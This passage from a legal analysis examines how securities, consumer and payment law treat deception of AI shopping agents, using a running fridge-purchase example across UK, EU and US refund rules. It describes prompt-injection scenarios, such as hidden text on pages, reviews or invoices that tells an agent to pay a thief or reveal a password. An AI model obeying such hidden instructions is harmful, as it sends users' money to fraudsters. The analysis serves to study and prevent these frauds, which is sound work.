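Online ratings are the closest equivalent in shopping to a stock's market price. If thousands of AI agents consult the same star rating before they buy, a seller who posts fake reviews misleads all of them, including agents that never process the reviews. Their users could argue, like the shareholders in *Basic*, that they relied on the rating being accurate. The argument is weaker than for shares because few people make money by correcting a false rating, so a court has less reason to presume that ratings are normally accurate.

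Manipulation law might transfer better because it doesn't require a common price. It now applies only to financial markets, but legislators could write a similar rule for shopping that bans sending software a false or misleading signal to win a sale or a payment. The rule would cover both the fake shop and hidden text made to look as if it came from the user.

The steering case is harder. Coscia's defence that every order was real resembles the seller's defence that every statement on its page is true, and Coscia lost. But his orders implied a willingness to trade that he didn't have, whereas the seller does want to sell Ana the fridge for £590. Unless the page hides something comparable, the seller is more like the Norwegian traders, who found out how a program behaved and made genuine deals with it.

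## Consumer law: whether the average-consumer test can cover an AI shopper

Consumer protection law depends even less than securities law on anyone having been deceived. A shareholder must at least have traded at a price that a lie affected, but a regulator can act against a misleading advertisement before anybody has bought anything. The difficulty for Ana is that the law judges the page by its effect on a hypothetical shopper, whom legislators have always pictured as human.

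### The hypothetical shopper

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices. It explained what it means by "deceptive" in a 1983 policy statement. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) divides the FTC's test for deception into three elements. The practice must mislead a consumer or be likely to, the consumer's interpretation must be reasonable in the circumstances, and the representation must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does.

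The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices likely to deceive average consumers and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. EU law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 uses nearly the same test. Ashurst's *Free agent?* (2026) explains that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking the Act's rules.

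All three laws let a regulator adjust the hypothetical shopper to the audience. If a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. The European and UK rules make a similar adjustment when a trader directs a practice at a particular group, and they give extra protection to people whose age, illness or credulity makes them easier to mislead.

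In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, provided evidence shows that these would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person. An Italian lender had offered unrelated insurance to people applying for personal loans. Italy's competition authority fined it €4.7 million, partly because customers could easily think they had to take the insurance to get the money. The Italian court hearing the lender's appeal asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory. The Court of Justice also said that offering the two products together is not automatically unfair.

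The ruling ties the test more closely to how people actually behave. A regulator can now bring in psychological research on how people misjudge offers, but an AI model may have different weaknesses. A false countdown timer on a website breaks the law because it makes people hurry, even if every visitor that day was software that ignored it. A page that fools only software does not break the law under this test, because it would not mislead the hypothetical human shopper.

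### When the buyer sues

Ana's position is weaker if she brings a claim herself. American consumers cannot sue under the federal Act, but every state has a similar statute. Gillis and colleagues report that all fifty allow private claims, although Mississippi has added so many restrictions that the right barely exists. Some states require the claimant to show reliance, while others require only that the practice caused the loss.

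| State | What a private claimant must show about the deception |
|---|---|
| Texas | She relied on the false or misleading act to her detriment |
| Indiana, Wyoming | The statute gives the claim to a person "relying upon" the deceptive act |
| Georgia, Pennsylvania | She relied on it, and her reliance was justifiable |
| California | The person who brings a class action over a false statement relied on it; the other class members need not have |
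| Illinois | No reliance as such, but the deception must have reached her, directly or indirectly |
| New York, New Jersey | The practice caused her loss |

In Texas, Ana would again have to argue that her agent's response to a false statement counts as her own reliance. In New York, she would only have to show that the page would mislead a reasonable consumer and that it cost her £600.

The most useful precedent may be *Shannon v Boise Cascade* (2004), from Illinois. Homeowners sued over allegedly misleading advertisements for the siding on their houses, though they had never seen the advertisements. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected their claim, but it indicated that the result might have been different if the advertisements had deceived the builder or architect who chose the siding. Ana's agent chose her fridge much as a builder or architect chooses siding for a homeowner. But the court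 was thinking of human intermediaries, and a defendant would argue that software cannot be deceived.

UK law has a similar gap between regulators and buyers. Regulations from 2008 let a consumer unwind a contract or claim a discount if a misleading practice was a significant factor in her decision to make it. Ministers kept those rights when the 2024 Act replaced most of the other regulations in April 2025. Ana decided to buy a fridge before her agent found the shop, so the shop will argue that its page did not influence any decision she made.

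### The view that existing law is enough

The CMA starts from the position that ordinary consumer law already covers AI agents. Its March 2026 paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, examines how these systems might affect consumers and how the law applies. *Custobots and consumer law* (Malloch and Rust, 2026), a commentary by two Linklaters lawyers, reports that the regulator considers the law to apply whether a person takes a decision directly or delegates it to a bot. On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement on how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents.

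There is a good case that the average-consumer test can cover an AI shopper. Consumer statutes state broad principles without naming technologies, so judges have already applied them to telephone sales, websites and apps. People have also always delegated shopping to relatives and assistants. The average consumer is a legal fiction, and a judge who can imagine an average terminally ill patient can presumably imagine an average person who shops through software.

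UK rules on information offer some support. Online sellers must give a buyer details such as the total price directly before she orders, which makes little sense if she has told an agent to buy whatever fits her criteria. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, a law firm's guide, suggests it could be acceptable for the retailer to give this information to the agent. If informing the agent counts as informing the buyer, misinforming the agent should count as misinforming her.

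Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues more broadly against new legislation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, grow afraid of it and then demand laws against it, as they did with the printing press, comic books and lifts. He thinks legislators can't predict a technology's development well enough to write good rules for it, and that the largest technology companies will end up shaping whatever rules they write. Rules about one technology also tend to treat nearly identical conduct differently. An Act about lying to AI agents, for instance, might set one standard for a false stock level shown to software and another for the same words shown to a person.

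He applies this to "dark patterns", interface designs that pressure or trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. In his view, fake countdown timers and false claims that only five items remain have long been unlawful, because the form a deception takes does not matter. He concludes that making new law in this area is a mistake.

Both authorities support the view less firmly than they first appear to. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the guidance that accompanies the paper, concerns agents that businesses use to answer customers, process refunds or recommend products. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) reports that the same rules apply to AI agents as to people, but it is describing agents that mislead consumers. Dickinson's examples are all tricks on people. Neither authority deals with a page that misleads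 a buyer's software but would not mislead a human visitor. Malloch and Rust themselves wonder whether tests designed around human behaviour will remain appropriate once agents buy from other agents.

### The view that the premise has gone

Bartholomew and Becher argue in The Regulatory Review that consumer law's premise of a deliberating person may collapse. They expect AI agents to become part of the infrastructure of markets, because an agent that decides which sellers to consider also decides which sellers can compete. A large retailer that controls the agent can favour its own products, and shoppers will find that harder to spot in a program that presents itself as neutral than in a pushy salesman.

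They propose labels, modelled on nutrition labels and verified by independent auditors, that disclose which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. Users could take their preferences and purchase histories to a competing agent. Every agent would have an off button for purchases with a personal or political meaning, such as a gift or a boycott. Since nobody can predict the market well, they would have the legislation expire unless lawmakers renew it, which partly addresses Dickinson's worry about obsolete rules.

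These proposals regulate the provider and would do little to stop people from tricking its agent. A label would not have told Ana that the fridge shop was fake. It also works only if someone reads it, and people who let agents shop for them have stopped reading. The auditors would probably be more useful, because they could test how easily an agent is tricked and publish the results.

In *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law*, Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, called shopping by AI agents the "blind spot" of the European debate on consumer law. He wants a consumer law that works for both people and machines, since both will shop in the same markets. Because agents can process far more information than people, he would have traders give them more of it in machine-readable form, whereas most critics of consumer law want shorter disclosures.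 He would also stop traders from blocking agents without a good reason, such as preventing bots from buying up concert tickets.

Busch favours article 23 of the European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants, which bars a business from designing or operating its website in a way that is likely to materially distort or impair an assistant's ability to perform its functions. The drafters adapted this from an EU ban on dark patterns on online platforms, which protects people's ability to make free and informed decisions. They left out the reference to free decisions, so a court would not have to find that software has a mind.

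In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, says consumer law should become more like securities law and labour law, which both recognise that people need help from third parties. He says the law should ensure that those third parties can help and really do. He cites Amazon's 2025 lawsuit to stop Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on its site. Amazon alleges that the agent poses as a human user.

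His comparison fits deception better than he spelled out. American labour law prohibits an employer from interfering with a union, and nobody has to prove that any worker believed something false. A similar consumer rule could prohibit a seller from sabotaging a buyer's AI agent. It would protect the agent for Ana's sake, regardless of what either of them thought.

Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola Law School, told Bloomberg Law that consumers should not have to acquire technology to fight the technology businesses use, because businesses would win. She prefers something like a building code for the internet, with standard features such as recognisable cancel buttons. That would help people who shop for themselves, but someone who has already handed the task to an agent needs a rule for the page the agent visits.

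### A lie that people could read too

Existing law handles the false-fact case well. Any shopper could have read that the fridge was in stock for £600, and a reasonable one might have paid for it. A regulator can therefore treat the page as misleading without considering Ana's agent.

EU and UK law offer an even simpler route, because both ban a list of practices outright, whatever the average consumer would have done. One banned practice is inviting people to buy a product at a stated price while concealing reasons to think that the seller cannot supply it. This covers a shop that advertises fridges at a stated price but has none to sell.

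The result is less certain if the lie appears only in data that the shop sends to software. Some agents now buy through a direct connection to a shop's checkout, so the false stock level might never appear on a page. An average consumer would not see it, but this seems a poor reason to excuse the shop. The agent gets the same information from the data that a person would get from a page, and a judge can fairly ask how a consumer would respond to the same claim in plain words.

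### Text that nobody can see

That translation doesn't work for a hidden instruction, because a human shopper who could read "Pay this account" would close the page, and one who couldn't see the words wouldn't react to them.

In *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology v Peelaers* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company was advertising when it put a competitor's product names into its website's metatags, which are keywords in a page's code that search engines can read. It made no difference that the tags were invisible to users and addressed to the search engine, because they were an indirect way to influence which site people visited. The Court was interpreting a different directive and did not decide whether the tags were misleading. But a court that followed this reasoning would probably accept that text written for Ana's agent is a commercial practice directed at Ana.

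A regulator could use the group adjustment to ask how hidden text affects the average person who shops through an AI agent, because a trader who hides text from human readers must be aiming at that group. This reading of the law is plausible, but its weakness is that the average user of an AI agent loses money without being deceived about anything. The regulator would have to argue that a practice can change her economic decisions without affecting her thinking, and that a payment by her agent is one of her decisions.

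A lawyer could also describe the hidden text as a misleading omission, because the trader failed to disclose that the page contains instructions for visiting software, which anyone would want to know before sending an agent there. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the directive covers preliminary decisions, including the decision to enter a shop. But Ana's agent, not Ana, decided to visit this shop, so the ruling may not help her.

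US law has a better tool in the FTC's separate ban on unfair practices, which can apply even if nobody was misled. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v Neovi* (2010), an appeal court upheld a finding of unfairness against a website that did too little checking before letting users create cheques, which fraudsters used to draw on strangers' accounts. The victims had not been deceived, since they did not know that the cheques existed. Ana's loss looks similar. A defendant would probably reply that she could have avoided it by approving each payment herself, but that argument will be weaker if providers advertise agents that need no approval.

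Consumer law also binds only businesses, whether or not AI is involved, so it may not reach a thief who hides text in a customer review on an honest retailer's site. A ban on manipulating AI agents would have the same gap if it applied only to traders, as article 23 does. Criminal law and the [refund rules](#) matter more in such cases.

### True statements arranged for a model

In the steering case, the two views lead to different results. Under UK and EU law, the seller's accurate page can be unlawful only if it would mislead the average consumer, and a human reader would see a slightly repetitive advertisement.

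Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, objects that the EU's ban on manipulative platform design covers truthful but especially persuasive offers that regulators think consumers would be better off declining. In his view, consumer law protects voluntary transactions from deception and otherwise leaves buyers to look after their own interests. His objection would apply to the £590 page, because to condemn it an official would have to decide that Ana should have bought the £450 fridge, when she might have preferred the £590 one for its longer warranty.

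This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on which fridge was better, but it has less force against a rule about how sellers persuade. Advertising aimed at people at least gives them a chance to notice that someone is trying to persuade them. If a sentence on the page means nothing to a buyer and is there only because it raises a model's score, banning it deprives nobody of information. It is hard, though, to draft a rule that bans such sentences without also restricting sellers who write clear product descriptions because agents handle them well.

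One could replace the average consumer with an average AI agent and extend the reasoning in *Compass Banca* to machine biases. Evidence would be fairly easy to produce, since an expert can show the same page to a model a thousand times. Researchers have begun [to run such experiments](#).

Busch doubts that anyone knows enough yet to define such an agent, partly because agents don't behave consistently. The same model can be cautious or reckless depending on its instructions. A provider may also update its model overnight, which could make a lawful page unlawful even though the seller changed nothing.

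A test based on the average agent would also permit a trick once most agents had learned to resist it, leaving buyers with the cheapest agents unprotected. Courts could adapt the existing rules for credulous consumers and judge the page by its effect on the weaker agents that the seller could foresee. Article 23 does not rely on an average, but a court would still have to decide when persuasion becomes material distortion.

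### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would repeal the 2005 directive and carry its substance over into a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. The average-consumer test would therefore survive in the EU. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026).

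Article 10 matters most for misled agents. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would prohibit traders from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". That last phrase might cover a hidden instruction, since Ana's money goes somewhere she never intended, whether or not she was deceived. It might also cover steering, and Dickinson worries about that kind of breadth. But the ban protects consumers and, unlike the European Law Institute's rule, does not mention the software acting for them.

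The proposal includes a new blacklist of deceptive designs, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. If the final list omits text hidden for AI agents, the Commission could try to add it. Listing it would settle cases about traders' hidden instructions much more clearly than arguing about what the average consumer would have done with invisible words. The Commission could also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

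Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the proposal also deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf. Duties on those agents and their providers would not by themselves prohibit sellers from tricking the agents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists protection in relation to AI agents among the matters that still need careful study.

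The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposed regulation, which would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. A text agreed in 2027 would therefore not apply before 2028. The regulation would not cover Ana's purchase from a British shop, so the CMA would have to decide how far the 2024 Act extends.

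## Payments: refund rules that depend on a person being tricked

Fining the fake shop would not return Ana's £600, but her bank might refund it. Banks are easy to find and can afford to pay, and British, American and European rules all require them to refund some of their customers' losses. Those rules depend on whether the customer consented to the payment, and sometimes on whether a criminal tricked her into consenting. Both questions are hard to answer when software sent the money.

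### Why consent matters so much

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 distinguish payments the payer consented to from those she did not. If a thief spends money with a stolen card number, the payment is unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay the first £35 if the thief used a lost or stolen card. She bears the whole loss only if she acted fraudulently or failed to protect her card or passwords, either deliberately or through gross negligence.

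A payment is authorised if the law treats the payer as having consented to it. Banks traditionally did not have to refund such payments, even when a criminal had lied to get the money. In 2018 a fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank has no duty to question a clear instruction from the customer herself. The judges left it to regulators and Parliament to decide whether such victims should get their money back.

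Banks call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam, because the victim pushes the money out of her own account. In 2016 the consumer group Which? formally complained about the lack of protection. Several large banks signed a voluntary refund code in 2019, but a victim's chances of a refund still varied from bank to bank, and Parliament ordered compulsory rules in 2023.

The division still matters because criminals make a lot of money on both sides of it. In the first half of 2026, APP scams cost victims £316 million, up 22% from a year earlier, while losses from unauthorised payments fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to industry figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

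### The British refund rule for scams

Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20* (2024) has required the bank that sent the money to reimburse the victim. It defines an APP scam as the use of fraudulent or dishonest conduct "to manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer into transferring funds" to an account she does not control. The money must go to someone she did not intend to pay or be for a purpose she did not intend. "Consumer" includes charities with an income below £1 million and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover.

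The fake shop meets most of this definition. Its owner was dishonest, the money went to his account, and Ana intended it to buy a fridge. It is unclear whether he persuaded "a consumer", because his page persuaded only her software.

If the rules do apply, Ana should get her money back within five business days, although the bank can pause this deadline while it waits for information. Under the regulator's *Specific Requirement 1* (2024), the bank may deduct an excess, which the regulator has limited to £100, and can then recover half of what it paid from the bank that received the money. This gives banks a reason to close fraudsters' accounts as well as to warn their own customers. The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). FF News reports that this covers over 99% of claims. The cap doesn't affect a claim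 for a fridge, but it could matter to a small firm whose AI agent pays its suppliers.

The rules cover transfers between UK accounts over Faster Payments, the network used for most British bank transfers. The Bank of England has made similar rules for CHAPS, which handles large payments. Neither set of rules covers card payments or transfers abroad.

### How careful a victim has to be

A bank can refuse a refund if the victim failed to meet the "consumer standard of caution" through gross negligence. The regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) lists four things that a bank can expect of a customer:

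- She should have regard to warnings from her bank or the police.
- She should report the scam promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment.
- She should answer reasonable requests for information.
- She should let the bank report the scam to the police, or report it herself.

The bank has to prove gross negligence, which means a significant degree of carelessness. It cannot use the exception against a customer whose vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself.

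Which? (2026), responding to a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) review of AI in retail finance, worried that a bank might treat the use of an AI agent as grossly negligent in itself, and asked regulators for guidance. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) already gives a fairly good answer. It describes the four requirements as the "totality" of the care that banks can expect and bars banks from adding others, and none of the four forbids delegating a purchase to software.

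A bank has a better argument if its warning reached only the agent. Suppose the banking app warns that a payment is probably a scam, and the agent dismisses the warning and pays. The guidance requires a bank to bring a written warning to the customer's attention and to make it specific to her and the transaction. It also explains that having regard to a warning means weighing it before deciding, which Ana could not do because she never saw it. The bank would reply that she had set up her payments so that she would never see a warning, and it is unclear whether a court or ombudsman would call that gross negligence.

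Banks can avoid the problem by contacting the customer directly. The government has changed the law to let banks delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect an APP scam and need time to reach her.

### Section 72 doesn't mention a deceived consumer

Parliament's wording is wider than the regulator's. In section 72 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Parliament told the Payment Systems Regulator to require refunds in "qualifying cases", where the payment went over Faster Payments and was "executed subsequent to fraud or dishonesty". Neither condition requires anyone to have believed something false. A fraudster who deceives an AI agent has still committed a fraud, or at least acted dishonestly, before the payment goes out.

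Ana cannot claim under section 72 directly, because it places a duty on the regulator and lets the regulator choose which qualifying cases deserve a refund. The regulator chose cases in which someone manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer. But section 72(9) preserves the regulator's power to vary the rules and to add further refund requirements for payments that follow fraud or dishonesty. The regulator could therefore cover deceived software by amending its definition, without a new Act. Changing "a consumer" to "a consumer, or software acting for a consumer" might be enough.

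### What Ana consented to

The scam rules apply only to authorised payments. Specific Direction 20 requires the customer's explicit consent to the payment or to a series that includes it. If Ana didn't consent, the older rules on unauthorised payments apply, and they are better for her because she doesn't have to show that a criminal tricked anyone. Regulation 67 of the 2017 Regulations lets a payer consent in advance, in whatever form the payer and the bank have agreed, so the result depends heavily on how Ana set up her agent.

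Suppose the agent finds the shop and Ana approves the payment on her phone. Freshfields (2026) explains that UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment. She must prove her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone), and a physical feature (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, her approval must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. Coyle explains that approving the payment ordinarily binds the customer, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the details.

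Ana has a strong refund claim because she approved the £600 payment herself, believing it would buy a fridge. The fraudster therefore tricked a person, and the scam rules protect her like anyone else who pays a fake shop by bank transfer. Without her approval, the claim would have been doubtful. This makes the approval screen worth keeping for large purchases, even if she never learns to spot a fake shop.

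Now suppose that Ana gives the agent a standing permission to spend up to £600 on a fridge, and authenticates only once, when she sets it up. The payment to the fake shop falls within that permission, so it is probably authorised. But she agreed to buy a fridge, not to send money to the author of the hidden text, so she can argue that the payment to the author is unauthorised and that the bank must refund all of it.

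The riskiest arrangement is to give the agent the password to her banking app. Coyle cites a Financial Ombudsman Service decision in which giving somebody unrestricted access to a card and PIN could make the resulting payments authorised, and a bank would compare the agent to the person given access. Coyle adds that the ombudsman often upholds complaints when the pattern of payments suggests fraud. If hidden text persuades the agent to reveal the password and the thief logs in himself, Ana did not make the payment, so the bank would have to refund it unless it proved that sharing the password was grossly negligent. The bank would lose even that defence if it should have required strong customer authentication and did not.

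### The argument that there is a gap

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, gives an example that is harder for the victim than Ana's. A very small business lets an AI agent pay its regular invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives the agent new bank details, and the agent pays him. The owner hasn't clicked on a bad link or approved the payment.

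The bank can argue that the payment was authorised because the owner allowed the agent to settle invoices and this was one. If the owner then claims under the scam rules, the bank can argue that the fraudster manipulated a program rather than a consumer. RUSI describes such payments as too "authorised" for the unauthorised-payment rules and not human-led enough for the scam rules. It also distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients. Wider permission makes it harder for the customer to argue that a payment fell outside it, so customers who give their agents more discretion would have less protection.

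Coyle reaches a similar conclusion from the purpose of the scam rules. They move the loss to banks because a criminal has deceived a customer into making a payment she would not otherwise have made. When a criminal deceives the customer's AI agent, the payment may still be authorised in law, although the customer exercised no meaningful judgement when it was made. Coyle thinks that deception, reasonable care and gross negligence are standards for human behaviour and are hard to apply when software caused the loss. She warns that such losses may not be covered by payment law, consumer protection law or product liability law.

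Which? also worries that a shopping agent standing between the customer and the shop could break the link that section 75 requires for credit card claims, as some PayPal transactions already do. It wants the FCA to check new business models against existing protections before people lose money.

### The argument for adapting the current rules

The bank's two arguments in the invoice example are hard to reconcile. To show that the payment was authorised, it has to treat the agent's decision to pay as the customer's. To defeat the scam claim, it has to argue that deceiving the agent didn't deceive her. An ombudsman could reasonably require the bank to be consistent. If the agent's decision counts as the customer's, she was tricked into paying, and if it doesn't, the payment was unauthorised. She would get a refund either way, subject to the exceptions for gross negligence.

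This seems to be the strongest argument in the dispute, but a court might not accept it. If attribution is decided separately for each legal doctrine, as Gervais and Nay argue, a court could treat the payment as Ana's when deciding whether she consented, without treating her as deceived when deciding whether she is owed a refund.

The wording of Specific Direction 20 offers some help to a consumer whose AI agent was tricked. A fraudster can "manipulate" a consumer into transferring money by controlling the thing she uses to transfer it. If "manipulate" required a false belief, it would add little to "deceive" and "persuade". A bank would answer that the consumer must still be the one manipulated, deceived or persuaded.

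The regulator's stated reasons for the rules also apply when the deceived party is software. It wanted banks to invest in preventing fraud, and a bank that gives a fraudster an account has made the same mistake whether a person or a program sends the money. Banks could fairly object that they did not choose the agent and cannot make it more careful, but that objection is about who should bear the loss, not what the current wording means.

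Existing law can also make some providers pay part of the cost. A company that initiates payments from a customer's bank account generally needs authorisation as a payment initiation service. If it is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds her first and then recovers the money from the company.

### The United States: who had the password

Regulation E governs electronic transfers from American consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments and transfers through apps such as Zelle. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and she receives no benefit from it. A customer who promptly reports a stolen card usually loses no more than $50. Unlike the British scam rules, Regulation E does not require a bank to refund a customer whom a fraudster persuades to send the money herself. A 2024 bill in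 Congress would have changed this, but it did not pass.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device" (a card, code or other means of reaching the account), unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. According to the official commentary, a consumer who gives her card to a relative or colleague is fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority she gave.

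This may not cover an AI agent, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. But if the agent runs on the provider's computers, a bank can argue that the customer furnished her password to the provider, which is an organisation. If it runs on her own computer, the bank can argue that she initiated the transfer herself with a tool, so no other person was involved. She gets no refund on either view, so an American Ana would almost certainly lose in the false-fact case.

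In the hidden-instruction case, she could argue that the thief initiated the transfer by taking control of her agent. He had no authority, she got no benefit, and she never gave him her password. The commentary partly supports her, because it treats a cash withdrawal as unauthorised if somebody forces the consumer to make it, so the person who physically makes a transfer is not always treated as initiating it. But a bank would compare her agent to the colleague who exceeds his authority, which is at least as natural a comparison.

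The customer's claim is much stronger if the hidden text makes the agent reveal her password and the thief makes the transfer himself. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. A bank might object that the thief obtained it from her agent, but the exception concerns transfers by the person she trusted, and she never trusted the thief. Her carelessness would not matter, because under the commentary even writing a PIN on a debit card does not increase a consumer's liability. So she may lose her money if the thief tells the agent to pay, but recover it if he tells the agent to reveal the password, even though she did the same thing in both cases.

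Banks will often struggle to tell these situations apart. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference in November 2026, where panellists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what its user allowed, a problem that signed payment mandates are meant to solve.

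### The European Union: refunds for fake bank staff

EU law on unauthorised payments is very close to the UK's, because the 2017 Regulations implemented an EU directive. The EU has no general refund rule for APP scams, but the European Commission's 2023 proposal for a new Payment Services Regulation would require a bank to refund a consumer if a fraudster pretending to be one of its employees manipulated her into paying. She would have to notify the bank and report the fraud to the police.

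Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025, and the UK Treasury still described the deal as provisional in July 2026. The new rules will apply only after a transition period.

The impersonation refund would not help Ana, because the fake shop pretended to be a shop, not her bank. Even if the hidden text had posed as an urgent message from her bank, the rule concerns a manipulated consumer, so it raises the same problem as the British one. Under a more promising rule in the Parliament's summary of the agreement, a payment counts as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes the transaction, and the bank is liable for the full amount. Hidden text that replaces a supplier's bank details with a thief's could reasonably count as changing a transaction, whether a person or an AI agent read it.

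### Cards ask whether the fridge arrived

A card dispute is Ana's easiest route to a refund in the false-fact case. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own rules, separate from legislation, that let a customer's bank reverse a payment (a chargeback) if the goods never arrive or don't match their description. The deadline is generally about 120 days. The rules don't require anybody to have been deceived, so Ana can dispute the charge for an undelivered fridge whether she or her software chose it.

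Coyle notes that credit card companies commonly suspend or reverse a disputed charge while they investigate, so the customer isn't out of pocket in the meantime. Someone who paid by bank transfer has already lost the money and has to get it back. American credit card customers have a legal right to dispute a charge for goods the seller did not deliver as agreed.

Cards protect customers less well against an agent that exceeds its authority. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a use is not unauthorised if the cardholder made it look as if the user had permission, which is called "apparent authority". In *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for certain flights. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights, and the appeal court made the company pay because it had given him the card and the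 fuel sellers could not know about the restriction. A shop that receives an order from Ana's agent is in much the same position as those fuel sellers.

This would matter in the earlier example, where a hidden instruction in a customer review led the agent to order a freezer from an honest retailer. The freezer arrives as described and the agent appeared to have permission, so Ana would probably have to return it under the shop's ordinary rules. If the thief had charged the card himself, she could dispute the charge because he delivered nothing.

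Most agents that buy through ordinary web pages probably pay by card, so the gap in the bank transfer rules may not yet have cost many people money. That could change, because the British government wants customers to pay shops directly from their bank accounts more often. It also plans to give payment companies a new right to lodge a customer's mandate for a series of payments with her bank. That would suit AI agents well and move their purchases from cards to a system in which Ana's refund is less certain.

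### The £600 in each system

In the table, Ana gave her agent a standing permission to buy a fridge and did not approve the payment herself. In the American rows, she lives in the United States.

| Rules | False-fact case | Hidden-instruction case | Steering case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and current EU rules on unauthorised payments | No refund: her consent covered buying a fridge (regulation 67 in the UK) | Refund if her consent did not cover this payment (regulation 67), unless the bank proves gross negligence (regulation 77) | No refund: she consented (regulation 67) |
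| UK scam rules, for bank transfers | No refund on a literal reading of "a consumer" in Specific Direction 20; refund if tricking the agent counts | The same, if the payment counts as authorised | No refund: the money went to the intended shop for the intended purpose |
| New EU Payment Services Regulation, once it applies | No refund: the shop did not impersonate her bank | Refund if the thief "changed" or initiated the transaction | No refund: no impersonation |
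| US Regulation E, for bank transfers and debit cards | No refund: the agent had actual authority | Probably no refund, because she furnished the means of access; refund if the thief counts as the initiator | No refund: actual authority, and she received a benefit |
| Card network rules and section 75 (UK) | Refund: the fridge never arrived | Refund if the thief took the payment and supplied nothing | No refund: the fridge matches its description |
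| US credit card law | Refund: the seller did not deliver the goods | Refund if the thief supplied nothing; probably none against an honest retailer (apparent authority) | No refund: the fridge arrived as agreed |

Ana gets no bank refund in the steering case under any of these rules, and that seems right. She received a working fridge from the shop her agent chose, and her bank cannot know that another fridge would have suited her better. Her complaint is about how the seller persuaded her software, so her 14-day right to cancel is more useful than a payment dispute.

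### The Treasury's question 15

The UK government is considering whether to change these rules. The Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, describes payments by AI agents as an opportunity for the UK to lead the world. It accepts that the 2017 Regulations predate modern AI and may not fully accommodate it. It invites views on how they need to adapt (Question 15), and lists consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments as possible areas for change.

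The government has committed to revoking the strong customer authentication requirements in the Regulations so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. Pinsent Masons argues that the current requirements suit payments that people initiate but not the many payments that software may make on someone's behalf. It expects new rules on consent and a clear allocation of liability when an agent's payment goes wrong.

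The Treasury said it would explain how it will carry out the reforms after the consultation. Meanwhile, the FCA is planning its own framework, which will cover an agent's identity, the authority its user has delegated, and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November the regulator published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms that it plans to keep updating. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions or move money, and that it warned these products can blur the protections consumers receive.

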